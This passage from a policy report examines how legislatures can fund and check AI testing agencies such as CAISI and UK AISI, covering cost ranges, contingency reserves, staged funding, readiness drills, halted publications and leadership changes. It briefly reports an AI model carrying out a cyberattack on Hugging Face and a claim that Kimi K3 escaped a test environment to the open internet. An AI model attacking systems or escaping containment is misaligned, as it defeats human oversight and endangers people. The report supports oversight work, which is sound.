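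Open-weight models may also need attention sooner. AISI found that those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, while a recent one was 4 to 7 months behind. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore has less time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. More open-weight models may become capable enough to justify a full test.

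Access to models depends on decisions by developers and legislators. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes two possible arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and would also review substantial modifications.

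Either deadline could change how many staff an agency needs. In the hypothetical CAISI example, an in-depth study takes six people two months. Finishing in 30 days would take 12 people, if the work can be divided that way. The mandatory bill would also let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a staff shortage could defeat the law's purpose.

### A forecast that failed within months

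UK AISI's estimates of AI progress in hacking show how quickly a reasonable planning assumption can become wrong. The institute tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, known as the time horizon. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over several years.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether progress had become permanently faster or the two models were exceptions.

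The difference between a doubling time of eight months and one of 4.7 months is large for a budget. After one year, the time horizon would be 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. After two years, it would be 8 or 34 times as long.

UK AISI found in other work that a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. In the middle case of the worked compute example, the agency spent $800,000 on testing closed models. If it lengthened its tasks at the same pace as the best models improved, and token prices stayed the same, the next year's bill would be roughly $1.7–2.3 million on the November estimate and $2.8–4.7 million on the February one. An agency that budgeted for the top of the November range would still run out of money if the February estimate was right.

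The timetable for replacing tests would have been wrong too. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a time horizon of 16 minutes. A planner who assumed that this would double every eight months would have expected models to reach 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, in 2029. A doubling time of 4.7 months would have moved that date to late 2027. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. The comparison is approximate, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and six tasks are too few to measure Mythos precisely.

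AISI had sensibly checked the February estimate by recalculating the trend with one model left out at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore did not depend on any single past model. But the check did not test whether the next model would follow the same trend, so a planner should not have treated 4.1 to 5.0 months as the full range of possibilities.

Legislators may also be using an older forecast than the agency. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the eight-month figure from the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI replaced that figure internally in February but published the new estimate only after testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A member of Parliament who used the published figure in March would have relied on one AISI had already replaced. Agencies should tell committees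 about changes of this size when they happen, in confidence if necessary.

### Putting a confidence level on a range

An agency that can't give one reliable cost figure can give a range and estimate how likely each budget in that range is to be enough. The US Government Accountability Office recommends this kind of analysis in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, and also recommends that agencies update their estimates as actual costs come in.

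The agency lists several possible values for each uncertain quantity and gives each value a probability. It then works out the cost of every combination, orders the results by cost and adds up their probabilities. If there are many uncertain quantities, a computer can draw thousands of combinations at random instead.

Suppose an agency expects to test 20 models but thinks it could be 10 or 40. Compute will probably cost $150,000 per model but could cost $50,000 or $500,000. In each case, the agency gives the middle value a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The nine combinations produce these results:

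| Compute budget | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 38% |
| $3 million | 63% |
| $6 million | 81% |
| $10 million | 94% |
| $20 million | 100% |

The most likely outcome is 20 models at $150,000 each, or $3 million. But the average across all nine combinations is about $4.8 million, because the most expensive combinations cost far more than $3 million. An agency that budgeted $3 million every year would overspend in more than a third of years.

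A committee could provide $3 million as regular funding and put another $3 million in reserve. The combined $6 million would be enough in 81% of cases. Covering 94% would take a further $4 million, which the committee might prefer to spend on something else.

These percentages are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. The calculation also assumes that the number of models and the cost of each one vary independently. If years with more models also tend to have more expensive ones, the $20 million outcome would be more likely than the table shows. The agency should publish its assumptions so that outside experts can try different ones.

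### When probabilities are little more than guesses

Nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability that Congress will pass a particular AI law. For this kind of uncertainty, an agency can describe a few scenarios and work out what it would need in each.

| Scenario | What CAISI would need more of | What it might need less of |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access continues | People who can start as soon as a developer offers a model | Nothing in particular |
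| The NSA carries out mandatory reviews | Specialists with security clearance who can work with the NSA | Its own tests of the same models |
| Private auditors review most models | People who can judge auditors and repeat some of their tests | Routine testing |
| Developers stop cooperating | GPUs for open-weight models, and tests of public versions of closed ones | Testing before release |

The private auditors are a real possibility. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk, would require developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations. The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license such organisations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new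 models.

The agency then looks for spending that is useful in every scenario. CAISI would need cyber specialists and up-to-date tests in all four, so Congress can fund them now. A large secure facility for storing developers' unreleased models would be useful only if developers or a new law allowed CAISI to hold those models. Congress could fund the facility's design and wait to fund construction.

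### A core, a reserve and stages

The core budget pays for work that CAISI will need in almost any future. Because the agency can describe that work in advance, Congress can require it to document the full link from objective to outcome.

The reserve covers needs that may not arise. Congress could leave it with CAISI, the Commerce Department or a central government fund. If CAISI holds it, the money is available quickly, but managers may spend it on ordinary shortages. The department can more easily resist doing that, but may prefer to use the money for another bureau. For a small testing agency, the simplest arrangement is to let the agency hold the reserve and to state in the appropriations act what must happen before it can spend the money.

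The act itself has to contain that condition, because under *INS v. Chadha* Congress can't give a committee a veto over releasing the money. But Congress can make the money available only once a stated event has occurred, and require the agency to send the committees its evidence 30 days before it starts spending.

Staged funding divides a programme into parts, each of which should be useful even if the next is never funded. The Government Accountability Office's *Agile Assessment Guide* describes a similar approach to software. An agile team keeps the cost and schedule fixed and changes how much it tries to deliver, whereas a traditional project settles the requirements at the start and lets the cost and schedule change as problems appear. A testing body could receive $2 million and six months to build the best set of tests it can for AI agents, then show the committee the working tests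 before asking for the next $2 million.

That approach can hide failure, because a team can always deliver less and call this a change of scope. The committee should therefore set a minimum for each stage, such as 20 working tasks that have been run on two current models.

Money that lasts several years makes both approaches easier. If a reserve expires in September, managers have good reason to spend it before then, even without a real emergency. The House bill for fiscal 2027 sets no expiry date on NIST's research money, so CAISI could carry an unused reserve into the next year. But a legislature loses some influence over an agency that no longer depends on the next annual vote. It can limit this loss by making a reserve lapse after two or three years.

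Australia's AI Safety Institute already has multi-year funding with a built-in increase. It has A$3.5 million for the first financial year and A$29.9 million over four years. If the four years include the first, the other three average A$8.8 million a year, about two and a half times the first year's amount. Senators could ask what the institute must show before each increase.

Every assumption also needs a review date. AISI revised its doubling time after three months, so an annual review would be too slow for such estimates. CAISI could check its main assumptions every three months and send the committees a short note only if one had changed by more than 25%. The Senate's explanatory statement for fiscal 2027 continues twice-yearly reviews of large NASA and National Science Foundation projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.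 CAISI is far too small for a review on that scale, but GAO could confirm a few of its figures twice a year, such as how many models it tested and how many results were late.

### What the Pentagon has tried

The Pentagon normally receives separate money for research, procurement, and operations and maintenance. This suits ships better than software, which is developed, bought and repaired at the same time. A pilot that began in fiscal 2021 with eight software programmes let managers pay for all of this work from a single budget category.

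Participants reported that the arrangement gave them more flexibility and saved administrative work. Congressional appropriators wanted objective evidence before expanding it, which the department found hard to provide because many other things affect how quickly a team delivers software. NIST's research account can already pay for salaries, contracts and compute, so the lesson for CAISI is mostly about evidence. Before giving CAISI any reserve, Congress should record how long the agency takes to respond to a new model. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether the reserve helped.

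The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 created another possible source of information, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee inside the Pentagon. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading and prepare a strategy for adopting and overseeing it. The act covers resources as one aspect of bringing advanced AI into military systems, but does not appear to require an estimate of the staff, compute or money that evaluations would need. The defence committees could ask for one to accompany the steering committee's report, which is due by the end of January 2027.

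### From $26 million towards $84 million

A staged plan can start at IFP's $26 million budget for a limited CAISI and end at its $84 million budget for a fully equipped one. The example below divides the $58 million difference into three independent additions. The amount and conditions for each addition are invented, and the staff numbers are based on IFP's average of about $456,000 per person.

| Part | Cost a year | People | What must happen first |
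|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $26 million | 57 | Nothing |
| More testing | $10 million | 22 | For two quarters in a row, the number of models that meet CAISI's published criteria is at least 50% above plan |
| Harder tests | $18 million | 39 | The best models solve over 90% of the hardest tasks in two fields, such as cyber and biology |
| Required reviews | $30 million | 66 | A law requires the government to review models before release |

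Congress controls the last condition, so it could put the $30 million in the law that creates the duty. The reserve would then have to cover only the other two additions, which cost $28 million a year. CAISI would probably not need them for the whole first year, so the reserve could be $15 million, enough to fund both for about six months. The first year would therefore cost at most $41 million.

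A second condition could require CAISI to show that it is ready for the money by filling 80% of its existing posts before it opens new ones. Contractors and borrowed staff should count towards the 80%, because otherwise a hiring freeze would block the reserve just when CAISI most needed help.

The main benefit of a reserve is speed. NIST was already working on its fiscal 2028 budget in June 2026. If CAISI discovered a new need that July, the earliest ordinary funding would arrive 15 months later, in October 2027. Hiring would take another six months, so new staff would start after 21 months, even if Congress passed the budget on time. With a reserve, they could start after seven months, with one month to notify Congress and six to hire. UK AISI most recently estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so under the ordinary process new staff would probably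 start long after anyone could download a model with the capability they were hired to evaluate.

The next table compares three plans over two years. If demand rises, it rises after six months, and CAISI then needs both additions that the reserve covers.

| | Build everything now | Core only, then the ordinary budget | Core plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending if demand stays low | $168 million | $52 million | $52 million |
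| Spending if demand rises | $168 million | $52 million | About $78 million |
| Months without enough staff if demand rises | 0 | 18 | 7 |

The zero in the first column is optimistic, since CAISI would have to hire 184 people in six months. If demand stayed low, building everything at once would cost $116 million more than the core. If higher demand meant 30 extra models a year, CAISI would miss 45 of them over the two years by waiting for the ordinary budget, compared with 17 or 18 with the reserve.

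A committee could also pay for an addition before its condition occurs. This wastes the cost, C, if CAISI turns out not to need it. If CAISI does need it, acting early avoids the damage, L, that the delay would have caused. When the chance of needing it is p, acting early is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

For the $10 million addition, with a 25% chance that CAISI will need it within a year, the damage from waiting would have to exceed $30 million to justify funding it now. For the $30 million addition, with a 10% chance, it would have to exceed $270 million. A serious cyberattack could cost more than either, but the damage from waiting includes only what earlier testing would have prevented. Although nobody can measure this precisely, the calculation helps members see whether they disagree about the probability of a threat or about how useful testing would be against it.

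CAISI could shorten the delay without hiring everyone early. It could keep a list of candidates who have already passed interviews and security checks, and sign contracts that let it call on outside experts at short notice. If this cut hiring from six months to two, the new staff would start three months after the condition was met instead of seven.

### Could the plan fix old tests in place?

Critics could object that a detailed requirement makes an agency keep running a test after it stops being useful. For example, if a law had required UK AISI to report time horizons on its existing tasks under its 2.5-million-token limit, the institute could have complied every year while learning less and less about the best models.

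AISI also had a good reason to keep the limit. Without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon, and a different limit for each model would have prevented comparisons. A law can allow for both needs by specifying the question and leaving the test to the agency. It could require CAISI to report how much new models help attackers, keep a small set of tasks unchanged for comparison, and list the tests it replaced each year.

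### Is a reserve a blank cheque?

If a vague condition let CAISI spend the reserve on "emerging AI risks", it could spend the money on almost anything. The House Appropriations Committee's instructions are nearly as loose. The committee wants CAISI's money to "advance artificial intelligence research, standards development, and testing capabilities", which would cover most of NIST's AI work.

In the example, $15 million of the first year's $41 million is uncommitted, and CAISI can't spend it unless a measurable event occurs. The committee can also limit what CAISI spends it on. If too many models arrive, for example, CAISI may hire testers and buy compute, but not start a grant programme. This is tighter control than Congress has over CAISI's existing budget, for which it has set little more than a maximum.

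The plan requires members to accept that money they set aside will sometimes go unused. Appropriators divide a fixed total, so putting $15 million in CAISI's reserve leaves that much less for other programmes. A reserve that remains unused for two years should probably shrink.

### Could someone manipulate the conditions, or meet them too late?

CAISI's managers would control some of the evidence for releasing the reserve. They could count small updates as new models, or keep easy tasks in the hardest category until models solved 90% of them. The Government Accountability Office could check the model count against criteria that CAISI published in advance. The law could also require evidence from an outside body, such as METR or UK AISI, to support the test results. Outside evidence would work better for hacking and software than for biology, where outsiders publish less.

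An administration could also block the reserve by publishing nothing, if release of the money depended on a published CAISI result. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A confidential report to the committees, or matching results from two independent organisations, should therefore also satisfy the condition.

The harder problem is timing, because a reserve that opens only after an attack opens too late to help prevent it. Less than a month after Obernolte withdrew his amendment, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte told the July hearing that this showed how urgent CAISI's work was.

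Conditions based on workload and test scores can give earlier warning than incidents do. Congress can also set a low threshold for the cheapest addition and accept some false alarms. If CAISI used the $10 million addition to hire staff and found after a year that it had not needed them, the mistake would cost less than a fifth of the $58 million a year that building everything at once would add to the core budget.

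No condition can cover a danger that nobody has thought to measure, so the core budget should leave some people free to look for such dangers. A tenth of that budget would pay for about six people, and CAISI could report each year what they had examined and which of their ideas had become regular tests.

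## Checking whether the money produced the capacity

A year after a committee votes money for a testing agency, it needs to find out what the money bought. It can compare the agency's results with the steps from objective to outcome that the agency set out in advance. No single figure is enough, because an agency can spend its whole budget and still be unable to test a new model.

### Seven checks

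The table applies seven checks to the invented chain, in which CAISI planned to spend $16.053 million on items including 25 full-time-equivalent staff, $3 million of compute and tests of 20 models. The results are also invented.

| Check | Result | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent against plan | $15.2 million committed (95%) | Whether delays or new priorities held up the work | The agency can sign a large contract in the last month to use up the money |
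| Posts filled | 30 of 34 on the last day of the year, but only 14 FTE over the whole year | Whether recruitment worked | A count on one day hides how late people arrived, and some may be working for another office |
| Compute used | $1.1 million of $3 million | Whether staff and tests were ready to use it | Low use can mean efficient testing, and high use can mean waste |
| Tests built | 50 of 60 hacking tasks | Whether the agency can measure next year's models | Easy tasks count as much as hard ones |
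| Models covered | 12 of 20 | How much of the field the agency examined | One quick test counts as coverage, and so does a test of a minor update |
| Time from access to finding | 5 of 12 results within ten working days | Whether results came early enough to act on | The agency can save time by running fewer tests |
| Decisions informed | Officials or developers used 3 of 12 results | Whether anyone needed the work | A reassuring result may rightly change nothing, and officials may credit a test for a decision they had already made |

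The agency committed 95% of its money, which is its best figure but also its least informative. It reached 95% only by signing a $3.3 million contract in September, after empty posts had left pay about $2.2 million below plan and spending on compute was $1.9 million below. The contract may pay for useful work, but the agency will not have the results until next year. A committee can spot this by asking for monthly spending figures, and for the bills the agency has paid as well as the contracts it has signed.

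A committee can learn more from the other figures by reading them together. The agency had 56% of the staff time it planned and tested 60% of the models, so a shortage of staff probably held it back. It also used about $92,000 of compute per model instead of $150,000. If it saved the difference by postponing research, this year's results are unaffected, but if it lowered the token limits on its tests, it may have underestimated what the models can do.

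### Forty evaluations and two sets of dates

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, which summarises a NIST press release. That could mean 40 models tested once or ten models tested four times. A committee would need a list showing the model, the type of test and the staff hours for each evaluation.

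Two July 2026 assessments of Chinese models are more informative because they come with dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later and published the findings nine days after that. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and CAISI and UK AISI published joint findings seven days later, four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

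The evaluation of Kimi K3 took less than a quarter as long as that of GLM-5.2, counting from each model's release to publication, but it was much narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also examined general ability, safeguards on biology questions and resistance to hijacking.

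The quick assessment was still useful. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of its 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A security agency could start preparing from these results while the testers continued. Committees should therefore ask for two dates, one for the first warning and one for the full assessment.

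Legislators should also ask what the agency missed. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August that, according to outside researchers, Kimi K3 had since escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint findings do not cover this kind of behaviour.

"Covered" can also mean different things. CAISI (2026) lists both its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as sources in its full report on GLM-5.2. Using both is reasonable, but a committee paying for independent tests should know which source each finding depends on.

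The evidence on whether testing influences decisions is less encouraging. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration's export controls took it offline in 2026, and that CAISI's director was briefed on what the model could do. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their new models, but credited CAISI with none.

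Those credits are a weak measure, because CAISI reports to developers in confidence and each developer chooses what to publish. A committee would learn more by asking the people who received the results whether each one changed a decision, confirmed one or was of no use. If the committee counted only changed decisions, testers would have a reason to make their findings sound alarming.

### A readiness exercise

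Year-end figures describe the models that happened to appear. A readiness exercise shows whether an agency could cope with one it did not expect. It could work like this:

1. An outside reviewer secretly prepares a model, for example by training an open-weight model further on one kind of hacking exercise. The reviewer then knows what the agency ought to find. The skill should be easy to measure but not dangerous.
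2. The reviewer hands over the model without warning or documentation and starts the clock.
3. The agency has ten working days to report whether the model gives attackers significant new help, and how sure it is.
4. The reviewer checks the answer and records where the time went, such as three days waiting for GPUs or a week waiting for the only cyber specialist to return from leave.
5. The committee receives the full result in private. It publishes whether the agency met the deadline and whether it found the skill.

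On the earlier assumptions, a quick test takes 480 staff hours, which cost $60,000, and $60,000 of compute. If the reviewer needed 320 hours at the same rate, the exercise would cost about $160,000, or 0.6% of the $27 million requested for CAISI. It would also take six people away from their usual work for two weeks, so the reviewer should be able to stop it if an important model comes out.

Passing one exercise is weak evidence that an agency can reliably meet the deadline, and passing two is only modest evidence. An agency that would meet the deadline 60% of the time has a 36% chance of passing twice in a row, compared with 81% for an agency that would meet it 90% of the time. A committee should therefore read passes alongside the dates of real tests. A failure can be more informative, because the reviewer's record shows what went wrong.

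Testing Kimi K3 was close to an unplanned drill, since the institutes had to respond quickly to a model they did not control. But they set their own deadline and chose their own tests, and nobody outside the institutes checked the result. They also worked together, so the seven days they took do not show what CAISI could have done alone.

In October 2026, CAISI published guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The guidance recommends drills and independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI would therefore find it hard to object in principle to similar checks on its own work.

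The agency should not be able to choose or dismiss its reviewer. According to the Associated Press's November story on CAISI, the private firms that evaluate developers' models lack this independence, because developers can limit the firms' access or stop using them. A national laboratory could review CAISI, or CAISI and UK AISI could run exercises for each other.

### When CAISI's assessments stopped

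A committee can do several of these checks using published reports, as long as the agency keeps publishing them. In 2026, CAISI mostly stopped publishing model assessments.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week the page had disappeared, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later cited unnamed sources who said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI.

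President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, the same story reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman described the President's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

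The order suggests a possible security reason for the halt. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Publishing CAISI's own cyber results might undermine that process, but it is harder to see why publishing results on a model's general ability would. Some officials also saw the halt as part of a struggle over who controls testing, according to Hindustan Times.

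The halt was not total, since CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the reported order to stop. By mid-November, a list of AI news on NIST's website showed no later model assessment. On 24 November, the news section of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still featured GLM-5.2. Neither page is a complete record. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which seems right for model assessments but not for guidance.

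A committee that only counts reports might not learn whether the money produced the capacity. CAISI published at least three model assessments in fiscal 2026, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and NIST forecasts four for 2027 without extra money. All three cover Chinese open-weight models, which a count wouldn't show, and they contain no information about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

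An agency can also publish as many reports as before but cover fewer subjects in them. The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest reports. The main published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support him, because they cover only capability, security and safeguards.

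Members of Congress began asking questions before August, the date the Associated Press gives. Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". On 13 August, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted announcement and the directors' departures, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He requested answers by 1 September.

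Neither letter asks how many models CAISI had tested since June, how long the tests took or what they cost. The answers would have shown whether CAISI's capacity had fallen along with its publications.

A legal duty to publish would help, but the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows its limits. The law requires that office to post its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it moved them, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to demand answers.

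By then, the Defense Secretary had ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Members would have had earlier warning from the staff figures than from a missing report.

### Who runs CAISI

Three people led CAISI between April and July 2026. Collin Burns led it for four days and Chris Fall for three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director since July.

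Accounts of Fall's departure conflict. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned and that a department official described his appointment as interim from the start. Khanna cites press reports that the White House forced him out. Burns's removal has no official public explanation, although the press linked it to his earlier job at Anthropic.

These changes weaken any link that relies on a named person. If a director promises results within ten working days and leaves in July, a committee has nobody to question about the promise in September. Under the acting arrangement, Raman now speaks for CAISI and also decides how NIST divides its money among its laboratories, so a committee may not hear if CAISI needs more than NIST wants to give. In July, Raman was considering candidates for the permanent post, but it was still empty in November.

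In October, the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

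It is unclear whether the three have formally moved. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

CAISI would still formally sit under NIST and the Commerce Department, so the committees that fund it would question Lutnick or Raman about work that other people were directing. The White House supervisors also soon changed. Cairncross lost his post in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, succeeded him. An unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* said Trump wanted him gone because he lacked the credentials for the job.

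If CAISI's tests had little influence in the spring because its leaders were too far from the decision-makers, the move might fix that. According to the Associated Press, some people argue that it could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry.

A committee could check whether officials changed the testers' conclusions, even if it has not settled who should be in charge. NIST could keep a dated copy of each finding as the testers approved it, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could compare it with the version that other agencies received. If officials had changed a conclusion, they would have to explain why.

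### A delayed meeting in London and a quick answer in Canberra

British MPs had trouble even getting a meeting with UK AISI. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. AISI did not confirm the request for almost two months, then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and asked for a reply by 15 September.

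This is the committee's account, and AISI may have had good reasons for the delay. Its staff were testing Kimi K3 in July, for example. But an institute with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff should be able to answer a committee within two months.

Byrne copied his letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and listed him under the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade". The name suggests that the government has merged the science and business departments. If UK AISI moved as well, its funding will appear in a different department's Estimate, and comparisons between years will have to allow for that.

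Australian senators questioned their minister, Tim Ayres, in person in June. When Senator David Pocock raised the institute's small budget, Ayres replied that its capability "will evolve over time". Dudley-Nicholson reports that Pocock also asked why the government had not announced that it had appointed Kate Conroy, an air force AI specialist, as the institute's general manager for AI governance. Ayres added that the institute was set up much like the British and Canadian ones, which are also part of government departments.

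Pocock had asked about money, but Ayres's comparison is about structure. Australia's funding is much closer to Canada's than to Britain's. Canada's institute has $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year, and Australia's averages about A$7.5 million a year, but these figures don't measure what either institute can do.

The hearing took place in the last month of Australia's financial year. A senator could have asked how much of the year's A$3.5 million the institute had spent, how many evaluators had started work and which models they had tested. Ayres might not have known, but senators can ask for a written answer. "It will evolve" would have been a much weaker answer to those questions than to one about the size of the budget.

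### Examining secret work

Some of the answers should not be public. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The copy of their letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website is addressed to six officials, three of them in the White House, which suggests that several people share responsibility for these decisions.

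The annex lets an agency give most of its answer in public. Only people with permission can read the annex itself, and they need time to do it. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need security clearance. If the staff who handle CAISI's budget are not cleared, members will receive technical documents with no one to check them. A committee can arrange clearance for a few staff in advance.

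A closed session is better for follow-up questions, but a member who learns there that CAISI has no biologist may be unable to say so in a public debate on its budget. The committee and the agency should therefore agree beforehand which figures will stay public, such as the number of filled posts and the share of results that met the deadline.

NIST gives CAISI the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, which limits how much CAISI can withhold as classified. It may still have to protect a developer's commercial information.

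Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret work, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and UK AISI is not one of them. Ordinary select committees can take evidence in private. In Australia, estimates hearings must be public, so senators who want confidential evidence need another committee or a separate inquiry.

### No published audit

Audit offices can examine secret records and publish their conclusions without revealing the details. The GAO has a legal right to see most agency records, and some of its auditors hold security clearances. Britain's National Audit Office and the European Court of Auditors also have rights of access.

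There appears to be no published audit of CAISI by the GAO, of UK AISI by the National Audit Office or of the EU AI Office by the European Court of Auditors. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported on how government departments use AI, and the Court of Auditors reported on the Commission's support for AI investment, but neither report was about a testing body's capacity.

The lack of audits is understandable, because these bodies are new and their budgets are small. A full audit of CAISI might also take up a lot of its managers' time. A committee could instead ask the GAO for a much smaller check, such as verifying the dates, staff hours and compute bills for five randomly chosen evaluations. That would show whether CAISI's figures are accurate, but an accountant could not judge the quality of the tests.

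### Who can judge the answers

Few legislators have the training to judge a test of an AI model. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is an exception. The House Appropriations Committee has had its own investigators, but by August 2026 it appeared to be winding down that unit. Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although a science and technology team at the GAO now does some of the same work. British MPs can use the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology and appoint specialist advisers to an inquiry.

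More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what happened. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't vote on CAISI's budget or compel anyone to testify. Its industry contacts may work for the developer whose model caused the incident.

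When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which could make letters like Khanna's harder to ignore. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. A panel could gather expertise now spread across many committees. It would still need to work with the appropriators, who decide how much funding CAISI gets.

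Members can question how tests were evaluated without being able to run one themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has written about evaluating AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads every step would find it. Members can therefore ask what share of the records CAISI's staff read, and whether they found anything that didn't show up in the scores.

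Outside experts can then check a sample of those records. The committee could appoint two or three for a year, pay them itself, and require them to disclose any work for developers or CAISI. If they disagree about whether a test was good enough, the committee should see each opinion, because an agreed summary might hide the disagreement.
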